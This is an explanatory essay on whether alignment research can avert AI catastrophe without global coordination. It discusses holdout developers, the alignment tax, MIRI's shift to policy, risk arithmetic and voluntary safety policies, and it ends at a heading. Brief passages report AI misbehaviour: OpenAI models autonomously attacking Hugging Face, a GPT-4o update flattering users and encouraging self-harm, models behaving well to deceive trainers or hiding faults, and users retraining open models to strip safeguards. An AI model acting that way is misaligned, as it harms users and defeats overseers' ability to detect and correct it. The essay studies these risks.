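# Whether technical alignment research can prevent an AI catastrophe without global coordination

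## What does the claim say?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Some people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI believe that this work cannot prevent one unless the world's AI developers are also bound by common rules, because safety methods don't prevent harm from developers who don't use them. Others reply that good methods would spread without a treaty, or that one careful developer in the lead could protect everyone else. The disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to put their money or career into laboratory research or into diplomacy.

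### Terms

Writers on the subject use "alignment" in a wider and a narrower sense, and the argument about coordination needs only the narrower one. In *AI alignment topics*, Paul Christiano used the word in the wider sense, for building systems that "robustly advance human interests". In *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) used the narrower sense, defining the alignment problem as how to build systems that perform as intended, and so avoid a world controlled by misaligned AI. He distinguished this from the "deployment problem" of how and when to use powerful AI. A system that faithfully helps an aggressor is aligned in the narrower sense but not in the wider one.

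A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Frontier developers are in a race when each gains by building more capable AI sooner and so has reason to spend less on safety. *The Three Filters*, Amadori's essay on plans for surviving superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), describes how a race gradually reduces caution. Cutting one more corner brings a competitive gain and probably will not make the difference between catastrophe and success. Every developer can reason this way each time it considers a shortcut, so the cuts to safety accumulate.

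One commenter on *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, a discussion of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series on superintelligence, compared the contest between the United States and China to a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other side does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had. Here, defecting means trying to build superintelligence first. Whether the comparison holds depends on how likely each government thinks doom is, because the commenter counted a gain from arriving first only in the cases where the AI does not bring doom. A government that thought doom nearly certain would have little to gain by racing.

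A global coordination regime is an arrangement that binds every developer able to build dangerous AI, with checks on compliance. *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*, an essay on what it would take to survive artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human ability across most intellectual tasks), describes one. In that regime, countries would agree almost unanimously that deploying unaligned AGI would be disastrous, control access to computing power, and limit how many organisations have enough of it to build AGI. No such regime exists. Governments and companies have so far produced only partial governance, meaning rules or pledges that bind only some developers or countries.

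### The argument in steps

The case for saying that alignment research depends on a regime has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Several developers can build, or soon will be able to build, AI capable of causing a global catastrophe.
2. Even if researchers find a way to align such AI, at least one of these developers will not apply it.
3. One unaligned system is enough to cause the catastrophe.
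4. Nobody else, including a developer with aligned AI of its own, can stop that system in time.
5. So an alignment method prevents the catastrophe only under a regime that binds every one of these developers.

A holdout is a developer that does not apply alignment methods or does not join an agreement. There is an economic reason to expect holdouts. In his 2023 talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, an AI safety academic then at Cambridge, pointed out that safety is both expensive and a common good. Keeping a human in the loop, for instance, will become very costly. A developer that lowers the risk of human extinction bears the full cost but shares the benefit with everybody on Earth, so each developer has too little incentive to invest. This cost is called the alignment tax, and its size is an empirical question.

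A holdout need not be reckless; it may be a developer that wants to apply an alignment method but fears that a rival will deploy first. *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* describes a hypothetical scenario in which DeepMind has a giant alignment team and is almost ready to deploy an aligned AGI when it receives false intelligence that Microsoft is about to deploy one. DeepMind's chief executive reasons that his own system is more likely to go well than Microsoft's, so he releases it before he is sure of it, and everybody dies.

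The same essay assumes that deploying unaligned AGI means doom and that nobody will be able to stop the system afterwards (premises 3 and 4). This is a strong assumption, and much of the disagreement about the whole argument is over whether to accept it.

The four premises establish that a single holdout is fatal, but not that only a binding worldwide regime can remove the last holdout, which the conclusion also requires. Other things might remove it, such as common knowledge of the danger. *Coordination by common knowledge to prevent uncontrollable AI* responds to the familiar objection that nobody could achieve or enforce global regulation because of the unilateralist's curse. The curse is that when many parties can each take a dangerous step alone, the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to take it, even if all the others hold back. The paper answers that people also coordinate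 without formal rules when everyone knows of a danger and knows that everyone else knows. It cites psychological research by De Freitas and colleagues that links this kind of common knowledge to cooperation. But that research is far removed from the behavior of rival states and companies, and common knowledge would do little to restrain a developer who does not believe in the danger.

A different route came up in the comments on *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, in reply to the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma. The United States would first set up a national commission with the power to check and ban AI systems and training runs, and China would then plausibly do the same. If either route worked, premises 1, 3 and 4 could all be true and the conclusion would still be false.

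The argument does not include the claim that a global coordination regime is achievable. Someone who accepts every step but thinks such a regime is impossible should conclude that alignment research will not prevent a catastrophe, and should not expect a treaty to prevent one either.

### Three readings of "meaningful"

The claim that alignment research is not meaningful without global coordination can mean different things. The mildest version is that the research cannot be relied on to prevent a catastrophe by itself. A middle version is that the research lowers the risk somewhat but would be worth more with global coordination. The harshest version is that the research is worth nothing without it.

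Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of causing a global catastrophe with an unaligned system, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If one developer adopts an alignment method that works perfectly, the chance falls to 34%. If four adopt it, the chance is 10%, and it reaches zero only when all five do. Voluntary adoption by four developers would therefore remove about three quarters of the risk, but alignment research would not be enough to eliminate it while the fifth developer declined to use the method.

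If the 10% were 100%, the chance of catastrophe would stay at 100% until the last developer adopted the method, and all the earlier adoptions would achieve nothing. So "worth nothing" is true only if the holdouts are nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, or if there are so many of them that converting a few makes no visible difference.

Evidence can therefore count against one version of the claim but not another. Proof that some capable developer will never use alignment methods would establish that the research is not enough. It would not show how much the research lowers the risk, since that developer might be slow or might avoid a catastrophe by luck. A record of safety methods spreading from company to company would be evidence against "worth nothing", but it would not refute "not enough", because some developer could still refuse to use them.

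The versions of the claim are easily confused in public argument. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* says that the efforts of the White House, some world leaders and many AI companies "won't be enough", and that the only remedy is to stop developing AI models until a proper discussion of safety has taken place. "Won't be enough" is the mildest version of the claim, but the title goes further than even the harshest version by implying that safety research does more harm than good. That would need a separate argument, because showing that a measure falls short does not show that it does harm.

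### Is either one necessary, or sufficient?

In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) set aside about $120,000 for independent researchers. A forum post advertising the scheme led to an early and unusually direct exchange on the question. One reader commented that they wanted alignment solved, but not yet, and would prefer society's institutions to be better prepared first. Krueger, posting as capybaralet, replied that improving institutions did seem more important at the time than technical work for reducing the risk of extinction. He thought the best argument against working on institutions was that an individual might find it harder to have a big impact there, but he still favoured it because "strong global coordination is necessary and sufficient, whereas technical safety is plausibly neither".

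Another participant took almost the reverse position, writing that solving the technical problem is clearly necessary for a good outcome, while strong coordination before AGI arrives is helpful but not necessary. The participant added that coordination without an alignment solution is also insufficient, because a world that never builds AGI is an unrealistic goal. The participant drew on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has since turned from technical research towards campaigning for an international halt. Yudkowsky argued that nobody knows how to build a friendly AI, and that discussing an arms race is useless when every entrant is unfriendly. The participant found it fairly plausible, as good outcomes go, that a leading company builds a sufficiently aligned AGI and saves the world with it. A permanent world government without AGI,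 set up by Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, seemed much crazier to the participant.

When asked for his reasons, Krueger said coordination is necessary because a technical solution might not be enough, since present institutions are not designed for superintelligent actors and new ones might come too slowly. He considered it sufficient because a world capable of coordinating could refuse to build AGI for as long as it took to solve the technical problem, if the problem has a solution. He called that level of coordination a long shot.

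The two reasons don't fully establish that coordination is necessary and sufficient. The possibility that a technical solution falls short shows only that coordination *may* be necessary, as the other participant said. The argument for sufficiency treats a ban as a way to allow more time for alignment research, which gives that research a large role in the plan, although a permanent ban would remain as the fallback. The opposing account, in which the leading company saves the world, also has a gap. A third person asked why anyone should expect developers to share their designs for a friendly AI, and this objection stands unless the company can also protect people from everyone else's AI.

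By the end, the other participant agreed that better coordination makes the technical problem easier, that technical progress makes coordination easier, and that both are worth pursuing. The remaining disagreement was mainly about marginal difficulty, since the other participant thought that cutting the risk by 5% would probably be much harder through coordination than through technical work. Krueger's later career was in keeping with his emphasis on coordination. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* reports that he spent six months helping to establish the UK's AI Safety Institute before leaving in early 2024. In November 2025, he announced a nonprofit called Evitable and published an essay titled *AI is not inevitable*.

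In a second exchange, Roko (2023) argued in *Architects of Our Own Demise* that humanity needs both an alignment solution and a stable political settlement in which humans remain the main beneficiaries of civilisation. (Roko later added a note reporting a significant change of mind.) A commenter, Max H, replied that either a technical solution or competent global governance "would mostly suffice". Max H argued that governance good enough to stop everyone from building AGI could keep doing so indefinitely and would solve many other problems along the way. With a complete technical solution, the researchers in charge of the first AGI could make it do what they wanted, and Max H mostly trusted them to want something decent.

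Roko did not share that trust. Roko argued that AI researchers would end up with as little say over their creation as physicists had over the hydrogen bomb, and that even controllable superintelligences would displace people as an invasive species does. Another commenter, Carl Feynman, supplied the mechanism missing from Max H's position, in which somebody builds a trustworthy AI and asks it to prevent the creation of unaligned ones, and the AI works out the governance, persuasion and force required. Feynman was unsure that this would work, since some political ends may be impossible to reach ethically even with superhuman ability. The technical half of "either suffices" thus amounts to a denial of premise 4. Max H thought the world was on course to achieve neither and recommended pursuing both. Nathan Helm-Burger expected no near-perfect version of either and thought people would have to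 get by with poor versions of both.

The idea that each raises the other's value has its fullest statement in *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe*. The three pillars are technical alignment (T), safety-conscious decisions about deployment (D) and coordination between potential deployers (C). Survival requires a total of 100 points:

T + D + C ≥ 100

Scores of 33, 33 and 34 on the three pillars are enough, and so are 90, 5 and 5. A high score on one pillar can partly make up for a low score on another, but each generally needs a minimum, since leading developers must still adopt even a cheap and easy alignment method. Success on one pillar also makes points on the others easier to earn. If researchers earned 60 points by learning to tell reliably what an AI is thinking, just spreading the technique could earn another 60 for deployment decisions, because anyone could then see whether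 a system was aligned.

The points are illustrative, and the essay's author suspected that the model might break down under scrutiny, but it still helps locate the disagreement. In a sum, technical progress counts for something even when coordination is poor. The claim that technical work is "worth nothing without a regime" implies a product, T × C, in which zero coordination makes the total zero. Requiring a minimum on each pillar brings the model only slightly closer to a product, because the coordination pillar covers far less than a global regime. Cooperation between a few laboratories, or a strong lead by one of them, already counts as partial success.

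Each step of the argument, and each assumption behind it, turns on a question that evidence can at least partly answer:

| Step or assumption | What it turns on |
|---|---|
| Several developers can build dangerous AI, and one unaligned system is enough (premises 1 and 3) | How many developers are close to the frontier, and how much harm one of them could do alone |
| Some developer will not apply the solution (premise 2) | Whether developers adopt alignment methods unprompted, and whether a race makes them spend the gains from safety research on speed |
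| Nobody can stop an unaligned system in time (premise 4) | Whether one careful developer with a lead could protect everyone |
| Only a regime that binds everyone will do (step 5) | How much coordination is enough, and whether partial governance could supply it |
| A solution will exist for developers to apply | Whether alignment research can finish in the time a race leaves |
| Universal alignment would remove the danger | What happens when every developer has an AI that faithfully serves its own ends |
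| Coordination could do the job without technical research | Whether anyone could verify and maintain a regime without new technical tools |
| Without a regime the research is worth nothing | What researchers can usefully do while no regime exists |

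## Why might alignment used by only some developers fail to prevent a catastrophe?

If one unaligned system is enough to cause a global catastrophe, everyone's safety may depend on the least careful developer. People who take this view usually also claim that soon after one developer becomes able to cause a catastrophe, several others will be able to as well.

### Later developers

The best-known statement of the view is in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. The fourth reason is that other developers will catch up with the leader, because graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. Yudkowsky expected five others to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer could, and weaker and weaker organisations to follow. Even if all the powerful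 developers held back together, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

In his view, a careful developer would have to use its AI for some very large task that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned one. A system that is harmless because it is weak could not do this. A sponge is harmless too, he wrote, but building one does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He chose Facebook as an example of a large developer whose leaders openly scorned talk of AGI safety. He called the large task a "pivotal use" and gave the example of burning every graphics processor in the world, which he did not advocate but used to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be. An AI that powerful would be safe only if its developer had aligned it.

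*AGI Ruin* offers a technical answer to the danger from later developers, which is to build an aligned AI strong enough to stop them. It does not argue that alignment research depends on a treaty. Yudkowsky thought nobody was on course to build such an AI, but that is a forecast about alignment research. Someone more optimistic about that research could agree with him about later developers and still expect the first careful developer to prevent a catastrophe.

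Researchers have now measured how quickly others follow the leading developers, though only for today's much weaker systems. In mid-2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best of them were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Both gaps are far shorter than Yudkowsky's two years. However, they cover only hacking, and AISI warned that open-weight models might not reproduce the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

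### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had long shared Yudkowsky's preference for a technical answer. It thought a worldwide halt would obviously be difficult, and until 2023 it had much more hope that alignment research would somehow deal with the spread of AGI. In a strategy update, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans.

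The update sets two conditions for ending the halt. Humanity would need to understand such systems drastically better, and it would need to keep them from reaching "malicious or incautious actors". The second condition follows the weakest-link argument. Even after researchers had learned to build a safe system, MIRI would want the halt to continue for as long as somebody careless could get hold of a dangerous one.

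MIRI gave two main reasons for the change. First, it had become less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and it now seemed more plausible that somebody could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithmic ideas. Second, the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a shutdown was the most-read piece on TIME's website for a week in 2023. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario.

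In the update, MIRI wrote that policy efforts such as pushing for a halt "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. If governments would not agree to a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

This comparison is between two poor prospects, so a more optimistic view of alignment research could reverse it. One commenter on the update thought researchers might solve the technical problem within ten years, perhaps much sooner, because only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach. Another participant shared MIRI's pessimism but said that without it they would be much less keen on government intervention. Neither seems to have thought that the existence of careless developers was enough to settle the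 question.

There was disagreement inside MIRI too. Lisa Thiergart, who managed its research, wrote in a footnote that research was the organisation's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work to support regulation, such as work on safety standards, but over the next one to three years she expected more from influencing decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation. According to another footnote, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the resulting smarter humans.

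The update promised to keep technical alignment in a portfolio of research, but the portfolio soon changed. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced a new team for technical AI governance, which works on questions such as how to monitor the computing power used to develop AI. Two months later, MIRI (2024) reported that its Agent Foundations team, which studied the theory of how intelligent agents reason and choose, was leaving to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more doubtful that such work would yield significant results in time.

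By December 2025, MIRI was supporting only "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" (MIRI, 2025). It projected a median budget of about $8 million for 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, including most of its governance work. By then the governance team had written a draft treaty, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) sets out in full. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) listed six new papers from the same team.

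*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares, predicts that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. This prediction applies to a world in which nobody has a working alignment method, so it gives a reason to stop every developer today. To argue that a halt would still be necessary after some developers had such a method, one must also believe that a single developer without it could do as much harm as all of them together.

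### How the risk adds up

People far less pessimistic than MIRI can accept the weakest-link argument. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a critique of OpenAI's safety policy, points out that even if the company removed every risk from its own AI systems, other developers might still deploy dangerous ones.

Take the earlier example of five developers, but suppose that each has a 20% chance of causing a global catastrophe if its AI is unaligned, and a 2% chance if it is aligned, since no method is perfect. These figures are made up too. If *k* developers use the method, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

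1 − 0.98ᵏ × 0.8⁵⁻ᵏ

| Developers using the method | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 26% |
| 5 | 10% |

Each adoption still helps, and the first four together cut the risk by more than half. But the table counts each developer's risk only once, and a holdout that survives its first dangerous model will probably build another. If it runs a 20% risk every year for ten years, its chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, even if the other four developers are perfectly safe. The chance passes one half in the fourth year. With no adoption, the five developers together would run a 67% risk in the first year alone. So adoption by four of them would probably delay the catastrophe by a few years without preventing it. The value of the delay depends on how people use it, for instance whether they persuade the holdout to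 change its mind.

Even if every developer used the method, the risk would accumulate over time. Five aligned developers that each run a 2% risk of catastrophe every year have a 64% chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years. On these numbers, a worldwide rule requiring the method would not be enough, and developers would also have to keep improving it.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, so that one developer's outcome is no evidence about another's. This is doubtful, because the 20% might instead express uncertainty about whether unaligned AI is dangerous at all. In that case, either every unaligned developer causes a catastrophe or none does. The total risk is then 20% if nobody uses the method and still about 20% if four developers do, because the one holdout would cause a catastrophe if unaligned AI is dangerous, so partial adoption would achieve almost nothing.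 However, the holdout's ten-year risk would fall from 89% towards 20%, because systems that proved harmless in the first year would stay harmless unless newer models brought new dangers.

Aligned developers may also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether safety techniques fail independently or for shared reasons. Many techniques rely on feedback from people or other AI systems, and these could all become less effective at once if checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it. Suppose each of five developers has a 2% chance of failure. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would be about 10%. If they all used one method with the same hidden flaw, there would instead be a 2% chance that all five fail together. That 2% estimate would also be less reliable, because a mistake about the method would apply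 to all five.

Another assumption is that the risks are additive, meaning that each developer contributes its own share whatever the others do. People who expect safety methods to spread by themselves reject this because they think adoption by the leading companies would make holdouts more likely to adopt the methods too. People who worry about races also reject it, but because they fear that a holdout will take bigger risks when it sees a chance to overtake its more careful rivals.

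Critics most often attack the assumption that nobody can defend against the holdout. If a developer with aligned AI could protect everyone else, the holdout's 20% annual chance of causing a catastrophe would shrink. The protection would have to be very good, since stopping nine out of ten catastrophes would still leave an 18% chance of one over ten years.

### Why a solution may not stay applied

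Somebody else can undo a developer's alignment work after the developer releases a model. Anyone who does so becomes a new holdout without having to build a frontier model from scratch. The calculation so far leaves this out because it treats adoption as permanent.

Safeguards are easiest to remove from open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concluded that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any model. Protective techniques can at best make this tedious and expensive. Users have already trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The original developer also can't take the model back. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI returned to an earlier version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b,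 an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month.

Research on making models resist tampering has had some success, mostly in limiting what models know. Casper and colleagues found that developers can make a model more durably ignorant of a dangerous subject by leaving whole fields of science out of its training data. Removing examples of bad conduct from the data does much less to preserve good conduct, such as refusing harmful requests, if someone later retrains the model. This is discouraging because alignment concerns how a model behaves more than what it knows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the best methods for making a model unlearn dangerous material withstand only limited retraining by an attacker.

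Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even ordinary, well-meant customisation with commonly used data can wear away a model's safety training. If the original developer later fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only users who choose to install it. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, so the warning comes partly from a developer with a commercial interest in openness.

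Keeping a model closed does not fully prevent others from gaining its abilities without its safeguards. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Anthropic, distillation transfers abilities at a fraction of the usual time and cost, and the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic competes with these companies and was arguing for restrictions on chip exports to China, and its announcement includes no safety tests of the copied models. Whatever happened in this case, a company that copies another's abilities has to decide for itself whether to copy the safety work too.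 Someone who stole a closed model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, could also retrain it as freely as someone who had downloaded an open model.

This evidence is strongest for deliberate misuse. The safeguards that people remove are mostly refusals, and a model without them is more likely to do what its user asks. It may still be aligned in the narrow sense, but with its user instead of its developer. Loss of control is a different danger, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Tse and colleagues omitted loss of control from their list of risks from open release because they saw "no substantial evidence" that openness makes it worse. That finding is about today's models, few of which anyone expects to escape human control permanently. If a future model stayed under control only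 because of how its developer had trained it, further training could presumably weaken that control too.

### Are early systems too weak to matter?

A common reply is that the first unaligned systems may be too weak to cause a global catastrophe, so a developer that doesn't use alignment techniques would not immediately cause one. Experience so far supports this. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems in July 2026. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried it out. The attack was alarming but far from a global catastrophe.

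Relying on AI to stay weak is a problem because developers want to make it stronger. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* accepts that AI like that of 2010 cannot cause catastrophic harm, but rejects a plan to build nothing stronger, because the benefits are so large that many developers would build it anyway. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his sponge example. In the worked example, suppose that the holdout's systems are harmless for five years and then carry a 20% risk of catastrophe in each of the next five. The chance of a catastrophe within the decade falls from 89% to 67%, and the risk continues after that.

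Five harmless years would still be valuable, because researchers could study failures that do limited damage and governments would have time to act on them. Yudkowsky expected less from such a period than most people do. He thought some problems, such as an AI behaving well to deceive its trainers, would appear only in very capable systems, so a method that worked on weak systems might fail on the first dangerous one.

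A better version of the reply requires only that the holdout be weak compared with everyone else. A developer several months behind would release its dangerous system after others had already been using more capable ones to find and repair weaknesses. AISI described the gap in hacking ability as time for defenders to prepare. How much protection this gives depends on whether defenders can prepare before attackers catch up, and by AISI's measurements the gap was getting shorter.

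## Would developers adopt alignment methods unprompted?

Holdouts would be a smaller danger if hardly any developers wanted to hold out. Some people expect this, because an AI that reliably does what its user wants is a better product, and companies don't need a treaty to improve their products. Whether they are right depends on how much developers must give up to align their systems and how much of the benefit customers can see.

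### The alignment tax

Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, used the term "alignment tax" for what developers give up by insisting on AI that tries to do what people want. He distinguished alignment from competence. More capable models will probably misunderstand their users less, but he expected the alignment problem to persist. Developers therefore can't count on better models being aligned without extra effort.

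The tax may consist of money, computing power, delay or worse performance. In a short explanation of the term, markovial and Dakara describe two extremes. With "No Tax", the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all its performance, so the only choice is between unaligned AI and no AI. They expect the actual tax to fall between the two.

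*Alignment tax*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference wiki, summarises Christiano's two approaches. One is to get people to pay the tax, which is what a rule does. The other is to reduce it through research, by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easiest to align or making existing algorithms easier to align. If research reduced the tax to zero and alignment brought any benefit at all, each developer would gain by adopting it whatever its rivals did, so there would be no prisoner's dilemma for a treaty to solve.

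### Alignment as the limit on deployment

Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in 2023, arguing that alignment could be the main thing a company lacks when it wants to deploy AGI. He addressed people who wanted to win the race, whether to beat China or to build good products. He pointed out that current alignment methods rely on people to notice bad behavior, and that people will not be able to check 100,000 lines of code written by a superhuman system. A company could hardly deploy such a system throughout the economy if it couldn't ensure that the system obeyed the law.

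He also expected a strong public reaction. In February 2020, he and others despaired that society was ignoring covid, and a few weeks later the United States locked down. He thought boards, employees, journalists and security officials would similarly not let a company deploy a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He predicted that their response would be clumsy and perhaps even ineffectual, but often enough to block a system whose safety was in doubt.

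Aschenbrenner's argument is only partly about self-interest, because some of this pressure would come from governments. The argument also concerns deployment, but a model can do harm before any customer uses it. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in internal testing.

Even so, two events of 2026 support him, because in each a company slowed down without a treaty. In August, OpenAI put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

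### Safer systems or earlier ones?

Companies might adopt a method and use it mainly to release their systems sooner. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety at Berkeley, took this view in an online exchange about research into keeping AI reliable in situations unlike its training. He agreed with the other participant that he was more or less assuming companies deploy a technology when its reliability reaches a fixed level. On that assumption, he said, progress in the research "mostly just moves deployment-day a bit earlier in time".

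The other participant thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together, and might deploy when reliability and speed reach some combined total. To illustrate the difference, suppose reliability and speed both start at zero and rise by 10 points a year, and research then doubles the growth of reliability.

| Company deploys when | Without the research | With the research |
|---|---|---|
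| Reliability reaches 50 | After 5 years, reliability 50 | After 2.5 years, reliability 50 |
| Reliability and speed total 100 | After 5 years, reliability 50 | After 3.3 years, reliability 67 |

The company adopts the method unprompted in both cases, but the deployed system is more reliable only in the second. Critch thought reliability mattered so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct. Neither participant offered data. Companies have sold chatbots to hundreds of millions of people even though the chatbots invented facts, which could mean that the required level of reliability is low or that other qualities made up for the errors.

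Critch was confident that technology companies would keep trying, out of self-interest, to make their systems do what they wanted. He therefore thought one more researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries equipped with AI could bargain with one another, though he would reconsider if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying. This is awkward for anyone who relies on commercial incentives to spread alignment, because the same incentives would also pay for much of the research, and outsiders would add less to it.

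### Faults that customers cannot see

The main objection to the commercial argument is that customers pay for good behavior they can observe. If a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks, a customer who tries it on 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, and has little reason to pay more for a model without the fault. The developer is more likely to notice it. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, about 100 will go wrong, and the developer's staff can work on the failures they recognise. But if the model behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm, the developer may see no failures either. If the first failure is a global catastrophe, customers and developers won't be able to learn from it in time to prevent the harm.

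Commercial pressure can favour a fix that hides a fault instead of removing it. When a developer trains a model to win people's approval, a model that conceals a fault scores as well as one without it. A simpler problem of this kind arose when a GPT-4o update flattered users, and OpenAI later said it had given too much weight to their short-term feedback. Users noticed within days and OpenAI withdrew the update, which is consistent with the commercial argument. But flattery is easy to notice, and users would not have complained about a fault that stayed hidden.

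### Which methods have spread

The method that spread most easily was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel credits Christiano with inventing. People compare a model's answers, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. Within about two years, nearly every large developer, including the open-weight developers Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, was training its chatbots on preferences in some form.

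No rule required developers to adopt this training. Its alignment tax was negative, because it turned a program that continued text into an assistant that people would pay for. This is good evidence that developers will adopt a profitable alignment method without a treaty, but it leaves open whether they would adopt one that customers didn't notice.

Companies have also increasingly adopted written safety policies, in which they name the dangerous capabilities they will test for and the safeguards they will apply if they find them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, for a total of twelve, which matches the number in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Not all of these companies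 acted unprompted, since many had promised such a policy at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Publishing a policy also takes little work compared with implementing the safeguards it describes.

None of METR's twelve companies was Chinese. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counted twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025 and noted that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary. Z.AI has since worked with Concordia AI on the framework for open-weight models described earlier, so the idea has begun to reach Chinese developers.

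The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, publishes an index that compares companies' practices more broadly. In December 2025, its panel of outside experts graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta and the Chinese companies Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud received a D or D−. The institute campaigns for limits on superintelligence, and each grade combines many different practices, some of which are only disclosures. But the five lowest scorers include both American and Chinese companies, which suggests that nationality alone does not explain the gap. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe, the area that customers have the least information to judge.

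Open-weight developers face an additional obstacle because they can't enforce some safeguards once people can download the model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor conversations, block dangerous requests and ban users. To adopt these safeguards, an open-weight developer would have to give up openness, which may be the main attraction of its product, rather than a few per cent of its computing power.

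### A race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a "Race to the Top", his theory of how safety practices spread to companies that would not have started them. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that others can copy, and its reputation helps it hire. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

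Competition for recruits could spread a practice that customers never see, because AI researchers understand hidden faults better than most buyers do. But its reach is narrower than the market's, since it affects only companies that compete for the same recruits and only practices that those recruits have heard of. Amodei gives no figures, and he has an interest in believing that his company improves the others. He acknowledges that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. In the same essay he asks for legislation, including speed limits on AI development, so he evidently doesn't expect imitation to be enough.

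### What a safeguard cost OpenAI

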